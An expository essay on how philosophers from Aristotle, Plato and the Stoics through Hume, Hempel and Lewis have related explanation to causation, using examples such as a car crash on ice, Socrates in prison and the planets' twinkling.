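# Explanation and causation in philosophy, from Aristotle to explainable machine learning

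## What does it mean to say that explanations give causes?

Philosophers have mostly been concerned with explanations that answer the question why something happened or why something is the case. Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, as between a spark and a fire. Philosophers have linked explanation and causation since antiquity. Aristotle's account of the *aitia*, the Greek word for an answer to "why?", reads as a theory of both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, most people, including philosophers, still think of explaining an event as identifying its cause. Explanation became a subject of its own only in the twentieth century. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel gave the fullest statement of the deductive-nomological (DN) model, the view that to explain an event is to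 derive it from laws of nature. Many of his critics thought that he had misunderstood causation. Others have since asked whether a theory based on causes can cover everything that counts as an explanation.

Suppose a car leaves an icy road and ends up in a ditch, and the police blame the driver's speeding and the ice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* includes an account of this kind among its standard examples of explanation. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the American philosopher David Lewis describes a crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. These causes act jointly, and the crash depends on each, since without any one of them it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each has causes of its own, which are also causes of the crash. Lewis calls this whole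 converging structure the causal history of the event.

### Asking why

Someone who asks "Why did the car leave the road?" wants to know what caused the accident. Suppose an officer testifies that the car was speeding, and the driver's lawyer asks why anyone should believe it. The officer points to the length of the skid marks. The marks are good evidence of the speed, but they do not explain it, since the speed came first and helped produce them. Hempel called the lawyer's kind of question "reason-seeking" or "epistemic", and distinguished it from the explanation-seeking kind. Someone who asks for an explanation of the crash normally takes for granted that it happened, whereas the lawyer does not take for granted that the car was speeding.

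Hempel held that any adequate explanation of an event could also serve as grounds for believing that the event occurred. Someone who knew about the speed, the ice and the relevant physics could have expected the car to slide. The reverse does not hold, since skid marks are grounds for believing that the car slid but do not explain why it did. From here on, "why-question" will mean a request for an explanation, as Lewis uses the term.

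People also ask "why?" when they want a justification. A council official, asked why nobody had gritted the road, may answer that the forecast was for a mild night. That answer defends the decision, but it explains the decision only if the forecast led the official to make it. An official who had forgotten about the road could offer the same defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts.

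An explanation's *explanandum* is what it is meant to explain, and its *explanans* is what does the explaining. The explanandum must be stated carefully. Hempel pointed out that a request to explain the aurora borealis has no clear meaning until one says what about it is puzzling, for example that it appears mostly in high northern latitudes or that it grows brighter and more frequent with the sunspot cycle. A request to explain the crash is unclear in the same way. It could mean explaining why the car left the road at all, why it left at this bend, or why the driver walked away unhurt. These are different explananda, and the ice may matter to one of them and hardly at all to another.

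An explanans must be more than true. A bird guide's entry for a species may be accurate in every detail without explaining how the species came to look or behave as it does, and theorists of explanation class such an entry as mere description. Much of their disagreement is about what must be added to a description to make it an explanation.

Some explananda are particular events, such as a car leaving the road one evening. Others are general patterns, such as the fact that cars leave icy roads more often than dry ones. Causal claims divide similarly. "The ice caused the crash" is about one occasion, whereas "smoking causes cancer" is about a population and can be true even though many smokers never get cancer. A theory that fits one sort of explanandum may not fit the other. Lewis proposed his account for explanations of particular events, so a pattern whose explanation cites no causes would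 not by itself refute it.

### Events and facts

In *Analysis and Metaphysics*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1992) based a distinction between causation and explanation on the difference between events and facts. An event happens at some place and time, as when a car skids on a bend at twenty to eight. The *fact* that the car skidded then does not itself happen at any place or time. We ordinarily suppose that causation is a natural relation between events or conditions in the world. Explaining, on Strawson's account, is a rational relation between facts or truths, which we see in what we come to understand when we learn them.

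In practice, explanation depends on how the cause is described, while causation does not. If the skid caused the car to leave the road, it did so however anyone describes it. Suppose that the skid was also the most expensive event of the driver's year. Then it is true that the most expensive event of the driver's year caused the car to leave the road, but this doesn't help an investigator. To explain the accident, one has to cite the right facts about the skid, namely that it was a loss of grip at that speed on that surface. Strawson did not think that causation and explanation were independent. He argued that if the power of one fact to explain another had no basis in the natural world, causation would be no more than our habits of explanation projected on to things.

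In ordinary speech, "The collapse was due to inferior materials" could report either a causal relation or an explanatory one. Strawson thinks this is because speakers seldom need to distinguish the two.

Some philosophers doubt that the line is this sharp. Mendonça (2004), in *Explicação e Causação*, argues that the picture breaks down for negative facts and for explanations that cite a state of affairs instead of a change. The fact that nobody gritted the road seems to help explain the crash, yet it is hard to find an event of not gritting that could have helped cause it. One response is to count more things as events. Lewis includes the presence of copper in a sample, so the presence of ice on a road should qualify, and he later allowed that effects can depend on absences, as when plants die because a gardener fails to water them. Another response is to count facts themselves as causes.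 The choice affects the details of every causal theory, and philosophers have not agreed on it.

### Laws and counterfactuals

A law of nature is a general truth about how things behave that does not hold merely by accident. Hempel contrasted the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the generalisation that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Both may be true without exception. The gas law, together with the fact that the oxygen in a certain cylinder was heated under constant pressure, can explain why the oxygen expanded, but the generalisation about the school board cannot explain why Harry Smith, one of its members, is bald.

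The two also differ in what they imply about cases that never arose. The gas law supports the claim that if someone had heated the oxygen in this cylinder, it would have expanded, but the generalization about the school board doesn't support the claim that if Robert Crocker had been a member, he would have been bald. Claims like these, about what would have happened if something had been different, are called *counterfactuals*. Hempel found both contrasts illuminating but did not treat them as a definition of a law, because one relies on counterfactuals and the other on explanation, and he hoped to use laws to clarify both ideas. He called the problem of finding a better definition "highly recalcitrant", and no account of laws has won general acceptance since.

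Counterfactuals became more respectable in the 1970s, when philosophers found a way to say when one is true. The method compares possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might have been. "If the road had been dry, the car would have stayed on it" is true when some world with a dry road and the car still on it resembles the actual world more closely than does any world with a dry road and the car in the ditch. Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), used this apparatus to work out the thought that a cause is "something that makes a difference". For two distinct events $c$ and $e$ that both occurred, his basic relation is:

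$$e \text{ causally depends on } c \iff \text{if } c \text{ had not occurred, } e \text{ would not have occurred.}$$

More broadly, a *difference-maker* is any factor whose absence or change would have changed the explanandum. The ice is a difference-maker if the car would have stayed on a dry road at the same speed, but the car's colour presumably is not.

Lewis had to restrict the test so that it would not count too many things as causes. Suppose that the same ice also made a pedestrian fall. If we could reason that without the fall there would have been no ice, and therefore no crash, then the crash would depend on the fall. Lewis rules out this backward reasoning from the fall to the ice. When we ask what would have happened without the fall, we hold the past fixed until about the time of the fall, so the ice is still there and the car still ends up in the ditch.

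Defining causation as simple dependence still leaves out some causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the case of two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him; the second sees her pull the trigger and holds back. If the first had not taken aim, the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died. The death therefore does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, although that was plainly one of its causes. To include such cases, Lewis counted as a cause anything linked to the effect by a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, since by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's having aimed. Lewis's account handles this case, but it implies that something can be a cause even if the effect would have happened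 without it.

### Are explanations things or representations?

We can say that an officer explains a crash to the driver's family, that ice explains the crash, or that the police report explains it, but "the officer and the ice explained the crash" sounds like a joke. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) uses such mismatches to separate several senses of "explain": what a speaker does, what things in the world do, what a text does, and, less naturally, what a mental representation does.

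Craver holds the *ontic conception*, on which explanations are primarily structures in the world that would exist whether or not anyone described them. He imagines a teacher who tells a class that nerve impulses come from black holes inside the cell. The lecture might be clear and the students might repeat it perfectly in the examination, but the account would be false because nerve impulses do not arise that way. In his view, a theory of explanation must therefore say which structures in the world explain, not just describe the form of lectures and equations. He lists laws, symmetries and statistical relations among the other candidates besides causes, so the ontic conception does not by itself make every explanation causal.

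On the *epistemic conception*, explanations are representations of the world, such as descriptions, models or arguments, that are meant to increase knowledge. Hempel's view is an example, since he takes an explanation to be an argument whose conclusion describes the explanandum. In *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, Wright and Van Eck (2018) defend a broader form of the conception that does not require arguments. They object, among other things, that the ontic conception is modelled on single causal interactions, while explanations of scientific interest concern kinds and variables, and variables cannot collide. Critics also object that we rank explanations as better or worse, whereas a cause such as a patch of ice is neither right nor wrong. Craver had already accepted that ontic explanations cannot be right or wrong, so this objection will persuade only those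 who think that explanations must be. Wright and Van Eck admit that defenders of the epistemic conception have often failed to say what makes a description an explanation.

Writers on explanation use "epistemic" in different senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a reading of explanation "epistemic" if it does not commit anybody to the existence of the things an explanation mentions. Wright and Van Eck's epistemic conception does not question whether those things exist. They can agree with Craver that a report that gets the road wrong explains badly, and they point out that one can deny that explanations are things in the world and still hold that many of them cite causes. Only a representation can cite something, so "citing causes" fits the epistemic conception more naturally. A supporter of the ontic conception can say instead that explanations consist of causes.

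### Three claims in one

Somebody who says that explanations give causes may have any of three theses in mind:

1. The necessity thesis: every explanation of why something happened cites causes.
2. The sufficiency thesis: citing a cause of something is enough to explain it.
3. The definition thesis: it is possible to define one of the two notions, explanation or causation, through the other.

One can accept some of these theses and reject others. A philosopher who thinks that an explanation must cite both a cause and a law accepts necessity but rejects sufficiency. One who thinks that any cause explains, but that some mathematical facts explain too, accepts sufficiency but rejects necessity. Explanation and citing causes might also go together in every case without either defining the other, just as the equilateral triangles are exactly the equiangular ones although "equal sides" does not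 mean "equal angles". But if "explain" simply *means* "cite a cause", necessity and sufficiency both follow. They do not follow from other definitions. For example, if someone defined causation as one of several explanatory relations, necessity would fail.

If the necessity thesis is true, an apparently purely mathematical explanation of an event must either contain hidden causal information or fail to explain the event. Lewis accepts the thesis for particular events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a wider split among recent theories. Many philosophers who explain phenomena by their mechanisms, meaning the organised parts whose interactions produce them, hold that all explanations of why or how something occurs are causal, at least in an extended sense. Philosophers who analyse causes through interventions, meaning changes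 made to one factor from outside, need not hold this view.

Whether every explanation cites a cause depends largely on what counts as citing one. For Lewis, explaining an event requires only some information about its causal history, and that information can be negative. In his example, a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, and the explanation is that his presence was pure coincidence, since no plot figures in the recent history of his being there. Lewis counts this as explanatory even though it names no cause. His view is easier to defend than the demand that every explanation name a cause, but it is harder to test, because almost anything one could say about an event gives some information about how it came about.

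The case that naming a cause is sufficient to explain an event rests on examples where nothing more seems to be needed. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined someone's knee hitting a table and knocking over an ink bottle, which ruins the carpet. He thought that saying this explains the damage completely, without citing any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says the knock "caused" the spill tacitly claims that some law connects the two.

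A different worry is that there are too many causes. Lewis includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother in the causal history of the crash. An officer who wrote in the report that the car left the road because the driver's grandmother had been born would have cited a genuine cause. Lewis declines to settle whether the officer would have given a poor explanation or none, because we will gladly say either. But the answer matters for the sufficiency thesis, which survives if the explanation is merely poor and is false if the officer has explained nothing.

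Even when a cause is close to its effect, some of its features may not help to explain that effect. A cue sets a billiard ball moving and leaves chalk on it, and the ball carries both the motion and the chalk into its next collision. Only the ball's momentum helps to explain where the balls go afterwards. The chalk does not seem to be a cause of their paths, but ruling it out requires a way to tell which features of a causal process matter to a given outcome. If citing a cause is not enough to explain an outcome, someone with a complete and accurate list of causes still has more to do to explain it.

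The definition thesis concerns which notion philosophers should start from. If explaining means giving information about causes, a theory of explanation needs an account of causation that does not already rely on explanation, or it will be circular. Like many empiricists, who want every concept to be grounded in experience, Hempel thought that "cause", "law", "counterfactual" and "explanation" all needed clarifying, and that it would be circular to clarify one by another. He hoped to reduce laws to regularities of a special sort and to build causal explanation out of those. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher started from explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he held that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". On his view, our causal judgments reflect our attempts to unify what we know, and there is no separate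 causal order for explanations to capture. If Kitcher is right, we can't explain why an explanation is good by pointing out that it names a cause, because the thing it names is a cause only because the explanation is good.

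## What did Greek philosophers give as a cause when they asked why?

When Greek philosophers asked why something was so, they were asking for its *aitia*, a word that covered causes, reasons and explanations. They therefore had little occasion to ask whether explanation or causation comes first. The question became pressing once the Stoics, in the third century BC, restricted causes to things that act.

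### From blame to "because"

The adjective *aitios* originally meant "culpable", and an *aitia* was an accusation. Frede (1983), in *The Original Notion of Cause*, suggests that the use of these words widened in stages. People first asked who was to blame when something went wrong, then who deserved credit for something notable, and finally what was responsible for events in which no human took part. The last step was easier for people who were unsure whether the winds and the sea were agents.

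David Lévistone examines the oldest uses of *aitios* in a chapter of *Cause and Explanation in Ancient Philosophy*, and the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2026) summarises his chapter. Homer often mentions the person *for* whom somebody is *aitios*, but not what he is *aitios* of. Lévistone thinks that the word's negative connotations kept the earliest natural philosophers from applying it to their first principles. By the fifth century BC, when Herodotus wrote his history, *aitia* could mean simply "cause" or "explanation", according to the philosopher Bernard Williams, whom *Culpability, responsibility, cause* (2006) quotes.

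### Why Socrates stayed in prison

In Plato's *Phaedo*, set in an Athenian prison on the day of his execution, Socrates recalls that as a young man he longed to know why each thing comes into being, perishes and exists, and wondered, for instance, whether we think with blood, air or fire. Then he heard someone reading from a book by Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher who held that mind arranges and causes all things. Socrates reasoned that a mind would arrange everything for the best, so he hoped Anaxagoras would explain why the earth is at the centre by showing why it is best for it to be there. But when he read the books, he found Anaxagoras citing air, ether and water as causes instead.

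Socrates compares this to saying that he is sitting in prison because his body consists of bones and sinews, and the sinews bend his legs. The real causes, he says, are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it best to stay and accept the penalty. If he had thought otherwise, his bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia. He grants that he could not act without them, but he distinguishes the real cause from "that without which the cause could never be a cause" (Wiitala, *Causes in Plato's Phaedo*).

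Lewis's counterfactual test would not distinguish Socrates's bones from his decision to stay, because he would not be sitting in his cell without both. Plato wants a cause that explains why Socrates is sitting in prison when he could have fled, and the bones don't explain this because he would have had the same bones if he had fled.

### Taller by a head

Socrates had also once thought it obvious that one man could be taller than another "by a head". Plato has him object that if a head makes the tall man taller, the same head makes the short man shorter, so one thing has opposite effects. A head is also small, and Socrates finds it monstrous that something small should make a man large. He has a similar difficulty with the number two, since we can get two things by bringing one thing next to another or by the opposite process, splitting one thing in half.

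A modern reader may object that "by a head" gives the size of the difference, not its cause, and the Plato scholar Ian Crombie called the passage "a nest of confusions". Others find a consistent standard behind the examples. Drawing on earlier scholars, among them R. J. Hankinson and David Sedley, Wiitala states it as two conditions on a genuine cause *C* of something's being *E*:

- *C* cannot be responsible for anything's being contrary to *E*.
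- Nothing contrary to *C* can be responsible for anything's being *E*.

A head cannot be the cause of one man's being taller than another, on Plato's conditions, because it would equally be the cause of the other's being shorter. Addition and division cannot be causes of two, because they are contrary processes with the same result. Socrates' bones and sinews also fail, since they would have served him as readily for escaping as for staying. These conditions are very strict. Ice may put one car in the ditch and keep another on the road, because the second driver sees it and slows down, and the ice would then not be a genuine cause of either outcome.

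Socrates falls back on what Plato has him call the only "safe" answer, that beautiful things are beautiful by beauty. Likewise, tall people are tall by greatness, and two things are two by sharing in duality. Beauty and greatness are *Forms*, eternal and unchanging objects in which ordinary things "participate", although Socrates admits he is unsure what participation is. His companion Simmias is taller than Socrates and shorter than Phaedo. Simmias is taller than Socrates because of the greatness he has in relation to Socrates' smallness. Being Simmias can't be the cause, since then he could hardly be shorter than anyone. Greatness never makes anything small, so citing greatness meets the standard.

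But the safe answer also seems uninformative. Vlastos (1969), in *Reasons and Causes in the Phaedo*, argues that this is because readers expect it to name a cause. Forms are outside space and time, so if Beauty acted on one statue, it would have to act on everything else too, including ugly things, and the contrary Form would be acting on the statue at the same time. Neither could then have any definite effect. Vlastos compares the safe answer to telling someone that a chalk figure is a square because it has four equal sides and four equal angles, which explains why it counts as a square but not how it came to be on the blackboard. Plato would add that nothing could count as a square unless the Form existed, so for him the answer is about reality as well as classification.

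Vlastos also denies that the Forms are purposes, because Socrates says he still lacks the kind of *aitia* he had hoped to learn from Anaxagoras. Vázquez (2020) instead takes Socrates to mean that he failed to find something even stronger than an explanation by what is best, so the passage does not show him giving up such explanations. Wiitala looks for one notion of cause throughout the passage and treats both Socrates' view of what is best and the Form of Beauty as *norms*, which set conditions that a thing must meet. Socrates sits in prison by conforming to his judgment that sitting there is best, and a statue is beautiful by conforming to Beauty. This reading makes the passage more unified, but a norm does not guarantee that anything conforms to it. Wiitala imagines a Socrates who has fled to Megara and now thinks it would have been better to stay. This new judgment does not cause him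 to sit in prison, because he is not there.

### Aristotle's four causes

Plato's pupil Aristotle made a similar complaint about the Forms. They are always there, so they cannot by themselves explain why things come to be at some times and not at others. Something has to start the change. In the *Physics* he says that we do not think we know a thing until we have grasped the why of it, and then distinguishes four ways in which we speak of an *aitia*. Stein (2011), in *Causation and Explanation in Aristotle*, translates the passage, whose examples are these:

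- what a thing comes from and still contains, such as the bronze of a statue or the silver of a cup;
- the form, or account of what the thing is, such as the ratio 2:1 for the octave;
- the source of a change, such as a father in relation to his son, or a person who has deliberated in relation to the action;
- the end for which something happens, as when a man walks about in order to be healthy.

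Later writers named these the material, formal, efficient and final causes. "Material" is a loose label, since Aristotle counts the letters A and B as the material cause of the syllable BA. Two things can also be causes of each other in different ways, as when exercise produces health and health is the purpose of the exercise.

Textbooks usually apply all four causes to one statue, with the sculptor as its efficient cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* points out, Aristotle thought it more accurate to name the art of bronze-casting, which the sculptor exercises. He also separated causes in their own right from coincidental ones. The sculptor may be somebody's daughter, but saying that somebody's daughter made the statue doesn't explain how it came into being. Similarly, in Stein's example, an Elvis impersonator who is also a chef caused your dinner,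 but he did so through his skill as a cook. Strawson's distinction between causing and explaining rests on the same observation, that a true description of a cause may explain nothing.

Aristotle defended final causes against the objection that useful results can be coincidences. An opponent could say that rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water, and that it is a coincidence if the corn then grows. Teeth might likewise come up sharp at the front and broad at the back for no purpose, and animals whose teeth grow otherwise die. Aristotle replied that coincidence cannot explain why teeth regularly grow in this arrangement and why it regularly suits the animal's needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an argument that final causes are the best explanation available, not a proof that they exist. The argument's strength therefore depends on the alternatives,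 and natural selection has since provided one that accounts for the regularity.

### Proving a fact and explaining it

Aristotle, in the *Posterior Analytics*, asks what form scientific knowledge should take. His answer is the demonstration, a deduction whose two premises share a "middle term" that links the subject to the conclusion. The middle term has to pick out the *aitia*. He shows why with two arguments about the planets:

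| | Proving the fact | Proving the reason why |
|---|---|---|
| Every *C* is *B* | The planets do not twinkle. | The planets are near. |
| Every *B* is *A* | What does not twinkle is near. | What is near does not twinkle. |
| So every *C* is *A* | The planets are near. | The planets do not twinkle. |

Both arguments have the same valid form, and Aristotle accepts all their premises. One can reason in either direction because the terms "near" and "not twinkling" *convert*, meaning that whatever has one property has the other. But only the argument on the right explains its conclusion, since the planets' nearness is the reason they do not twinkle, and not the other way round. Someone looking at the sky may still need the other argument, because the lack of twinkling is easier to observe than the distance. Like the skid marks in the speeding case, the lack of twinkling is evidence for something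 it does not explain. Aristotle makes the same point about the moon. The way it waxes proves that it is a sphere, and its spherical shape explains why it waxes that way.

So a valid argument with true premises can fail to explain, as Hempel's critics showed again in the twentieth century with a flagpole and its shadow. Aristotle assumes that nature has an order and that a demonstration should follow it, but he offers no test in this chapter for telling which fact explains the other.

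An argument can also run in the right direction but fail to give the reason, because its premises are too remote from what it is meant to explain. Aristotle's example is the argument that a wall does not breathe because it is not an animal, and everything that breathes is an animal. This proves that walls do not breathe, but it does not explain why. If not being an animal explained why something does not breathe, Aristotle argues, being an animal would explain why something does, and he thinks that some animals do not breathe.

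Aristotle's favourite example of a successful explanation is the lunar eclipse. The moon loses its light because the earth comes between it and the sun. This explains both why there is an eclipse and what an eclipse is, namely a loss of light from that cause. If we stood on the moon, he says, we would not have to ask either question, because we would see the earth blocking the light.

The eclipse also shows that a complete explanation need not contain all four causes. In the *Metaphysics* Aristotle says that an eclipse of the moon has no final cause. Strictly, it has no matter either, since the moon undergoes the eclipse but does not compose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that naming the earth as the efficient cause would be imprecise, because the earth's coming between the sun and the moon is what explains the eclipse.

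### Four causes or four "becauses"?

Aristotle seems to accept both the necessity thesis and the sufficiency thesis, since he thinks we have an explanation when, and only when, we have given an *aitia*. Whether he held these theses in their modern sense depends on how one translates *aitia*.

Vlastos thinks that "cause" is usually the wrong translation of *aitia*. He rephrases some of Aristotle's examples as answers to "why?" questions. The Persians invaded Attica because the Athenians had raided Sardis, and the raid is a cause in the modern sense. A statue is heavy because it is bronze, but bronze does not *cause* itself to be heavy. A man takes walks because of his health, which may not yet exist and never will if he dies first. His desire for health could be called the cause of the walks, but in the Greek, the *aitia* is his health itself. The angle in a semicircle is a right angle because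 it is half of two right angles, where one truth entails another without causing it. Vlastos concludes that Aristotle's four "causes" are his four "becauses". If he is right, Aristotle required every explanation to answer "why?" but not to cite a cause in our sense.

Many scholars have followed him in replacing "causes" with "explanations" or "explanatory factors". Hankinson, quoted in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2000), uses the compromise "causal factors in explanation". Stein objects that the new translations can hide what Aristotle was talking about. Bronze, builders and goals are not statements or ways of explaining, and we can explain by citing them only because some things in the world account for others. This reading puts Aristotle close to Craver's ontic conception, in which relations in nature underpin the explanations we give. Stein also asks what, other than differences in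 how things are related, could distinguish four kinds of explanation and exclude bad ones. Aristotle says he sometimes uses *aitia* by analogy, so his applying it to premises and conclusions in geometry may not show what the word strictly means.

Stein left the question open in 2011, but according to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2024), his 2023 book, *Causality and Causal Explanation in Aristotle*, argues that Aristotle reached the four kinds of cause by thinking about causation itself, not by analysing why-questions. On this reading, the basic causes of change are powers. Fire has a power to heat and a rock has a power to be heated. When they meet there is a single event, which we can describe as the fire heating the rock or as the rock being heated, so cause and effect are more closely connected than two separate events would be. In the 2025 volume that includes Lévistone's study, however,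 Alberto Ross argues that the divisions set out different ways of explaining things, which Aristotle wanted to define before looking for any particular explanation.

Vlastos seems right about English usage, since nobody would now say that future health causes a walk. But even if some of the four *aitiai* are not causal, as Vlastos holds, they can all be real relations in the world, as Stein holds, rather than only ways of talking.

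### The Stoics: a cause is a body that acts

According to Frede, we find it odd to call a form or a goal a "cause" because we expect a cause to *do* something. He traces this expectation largely to the Stoics, who defined a cause as a body that acts on another body and so makes something true of it. A knife, for example, acts on flesh and makes it true of the flesh that it is cut. They held that only bodies can act or be acted on, but they counted qualities as bodies too.

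The Roman Stoic Seneca complained about the "crowd of causes" in Plato and Aristotle. If they included everything without which the effect would not occur, he said, four or five kinds were far too few. Frede notes that this objection works only for someone who already thinks that the active cause is special. The Stoics could argue that it is, because a statue's bronze only has to be present, whereas the sculptor has to do something. They also believed that earlier causes determine everything that happens, which drew their attention to single events. A thing's form and matter may stay the same for years, so to explain why it did something at one moment and not at another, we look for a change.

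Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the later third century BC, used *aition* for the cause itself and *aitia* for the account of it. In Frede's illustration, Brutus is a cause of Caesar's death, and the truth that he stabbed Caesar explains it. Strawson similarly separates causes in nature from the facts that explain, except that Chrysippus' causes are bodies and not events. Frede believes that the distinction goes back to ordinary Greek and that Plato observes it in the *Phaedo*. *Reasons And Causes In Plato* (Ledbetter 1999) agrees that Plato does not always treat the two words as synonyms but disputes Frede's account of the difference. In another chapter of the 2025 volume, Daniel Vázquez argues that the early Stoics held several related theories, so Chrysippus' scheme should not be credited to the whole school. Vázquez also argues that Chrysippus counted four elements in causation: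 the cause, its account, the body affected and the effect.

If only things that act count as causes, a list of causes may leave out much of what an explanation needs, such as the bronze or the purpose of the statue. Frede thinks that the Stoics accepted this at first because they cared more about responsibility than about explanation, although their strictest notion of a cause was meant to recover some explanatory power. Their rivals started from an explanation and called whatever it mentioned a cause, while the Stoics started by asking who or what was responsible. In their view, if a wise man says something false and a fool believes it, the fool is the cause of the false belief. The geographer Strabo reported that most Stoics avoided explaining particular natural phenomena because the causes were too obscure.

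### Epicurus: several explanations at once

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens at about the time the Stoics founded theirs, thought that people should try to explain things even when the causes were obscure. Tsouna, in *The Method of Multiple Explanations Revisited*, describes how he treated thunder, earthquakes, rainbows, the phases of the moon and many other phenomena. For each he gave several possible causes, often by analogy with things we can observe close at hand, and he kept every explanation that the evidence did not rule out. For the basic truths about atoms, however, he insisted on a single correct explanation.

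Before Epicurus, Aristotle had given more than one cause for shooting stars, and his successor Theophrastus had listed seven for thunder. Epicurus made it a rule to give several possible causes for such things, and he attacked astronomers who insisted on one. He also gave the rule a moral purpose, since he held that people need to understand these possible causes to have peace of mind. Critics have replied that he gives no criterion for deciding which things allow several explanations and which only one, and that searching for many possible causes might just as easily make people anxious.

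Tsouna defends the method as serious science. On this reading, Epicurus was not only admitting ignorance but also claiming that different causes really can produce the same kind of phenomenon. According to Marmodoro's review of *Aitia II*, Francesca Masi similarly argues that Epicurus saw the causes as natural powers that work differently in different circumstances and still have the same effect. Plato's Socrates had refused to believe that joining and dividing could both produce two, but Epicurus accepted that an effect could have several possible causes.

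The defence works better for kinds of event than for single events. Epicurus gave several possible causes for eclipses, where Aristotle had named one. Even if the moon can go dark in several ways, a particular eclipse happens in one particular way, and a list of possibilities does not identify it.

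## How did giving a cause come to mean citing a law?

Aristotle counted bronze, builders and purposes as causes. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill treated giving the cause of a fact as the same thing as stating the law behind it. Medieval logicians, the founders of modern physics and David Hume had each contributed to this change. Seventy years after Mill's book, Bertrand Russell argued that physicists had laws and no longer needed causes.

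### Powers, purposes and mechanisms

Medieval writers kept Aristotle's distinction between proving that something is so (demonstration *quia*) and proving why it is so (demonstration *propter quid*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Demonstration*, the English churchman Robert Grosseteste wrote the first influential Western commentary on the *Posterior Analytics* around 1230. Grosseteste held that a natural thing has a formal definition, which gives its function and so involves a final cause, and a material definition, which specifies how matter must be arranged to perform that function.

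We cannot learn from a thing's definition what it will do to other things. Grosseteste's example was scammony, a plant that physicians used as a purgative. People see several patients take it and lose red bile, and suspect a connection. They then give scammony when every other cause of purging is absent, and if red bile often follows, they conclude that scammony has the power to purge it and does so when nothing prevents it. William of Ockham agreed in the fourteenth century that we cannot learn a substance's causal powers just by knowing what it is, and much of his approach survived in later empiricism.

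In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers stopped looking for purposes in physics. Francis Bacon moved final causes to metaphysics and said that the search for them, like a virgin consecrated to God, produces nothing. René Descartes thought it arrogant to suppose that we could share in God's plans. Neither man denied that God had purposes. Descartes explained natural phenomena by the size, shape and motion of bits of matter that push one another, and he called the laws governing their motion the "secondary and particular causes" of what bodies do.

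### Newton's law without a cause

Isaac Newton's law of gravity did not fit Descartes's scheme. In modern notation, two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. The law accounts for the orbits of planets and comets and for the tides. But when one body pushes another, the effect depends on the surfaces that meet, while gravity depends on the whole quantity of matter and acts across immense distances. In the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), Newton admitted that "the Cause of Gravity I have not yet assigned", and he refused to invent one. He added these remarks in the *General Scholium*, an appendix written partly to answer Descartes's followers and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz.

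Leibniz held the *principle of sufficient reason*: nothing is the case without a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise, even if we usually cannot know the reason. A law that gives the strength of the attraction between bodies, but not the reason for it, does not meet this demand. Leibniz complained that Newton had brought back the "occult qualities" of the medieval schools, which named an effect and treated the name as its cause. He told Newton's ally Samuel Clarke that if a planet circled the sun with nothing pushing it inwards, its motion would be a perpetual miracle. Newton thought it enough that gravity exists and acts according to the law he had found.

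Newton and Leibniz disagreed about whether gravity could explain anything before its mechanism was known. Newton had explained the tides by gravity, though he thought that gravity had some cause of its own. Leibniz would not accept gravity as an explanation until someone supplied the mechanism that produced it.

### Hume on what we observe

In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what we mean when we say that a cause *makes* its effect happen. He assumed that every simple idea copies an "impression", something we have sensed or felt, so if we have an idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect, we must have had an impression of one.

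When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball arrive and the second ball move, but we see nothing that rules out a different result. If we did, we could predict the outcome of the first collision we ever saw. For all we could tell beforehand, both balls might stop or the first might bounce straight back. We do not find the connection by looking inwards either. Hume argues that we do not feel our own power when we decide to move an arm, because a man whose arm has just become paralysed makes the same effort, with the same feeling of command, and nothing happens. The will also moves the arm through muscles and nerves that most people know nothing about, so they can hardly be feeling how it does so.

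The hundredth collision looks just like the first, yet after seeing many of them we say that the events are connected. Hume concludes that the only new thing is in us. We have acquired a habit of expecting the second ball to move, and we project this feeling of expectation on to the balls. He therefore offers two definitions of a cause:

1. an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second;
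2. an object followed by another, whose appearance always leads us to think of the other.

According to Hume, when we say that the vibration of a string causes a sound, we mean either that similar vibrations have always been followed by similar sounds, or that on noticing the vibration we expect the sound. The first can be true without the second, since one kind of event may regularly follow another where nobody ever sees them. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume imagined critics protesting that causes would go on working even if there were no minds. He granted that the successions would continue without us, but held that the necessity exists only in the mind.

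After his first definition of a cause, Hume added that, "in other words", if the first object had not existed, the second never would have. Jovanović and Lazarević point out in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack* (2025) that this is a different claim. The definition is about a pattern among many similar events, while the addition is about what would have happened on one occasion. Lewis later built his counterfactual theory on the addition. Hume's immediate successors followed the first definition, under which every causal claim about a single event is partly a claim about similar events.

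The definition also ruled out Aristotle's division of causes into four kinds. Hume argued in the *Treatise* that constant conjunction makes something an efficient cause, and that nothing without it is a cause of any kind. He also argued that no one can prove that whatever begins to exist must have a cause, because we can conceive of something beginning to exist without one. Leibniz's principle therefore could not be a truth of reason.

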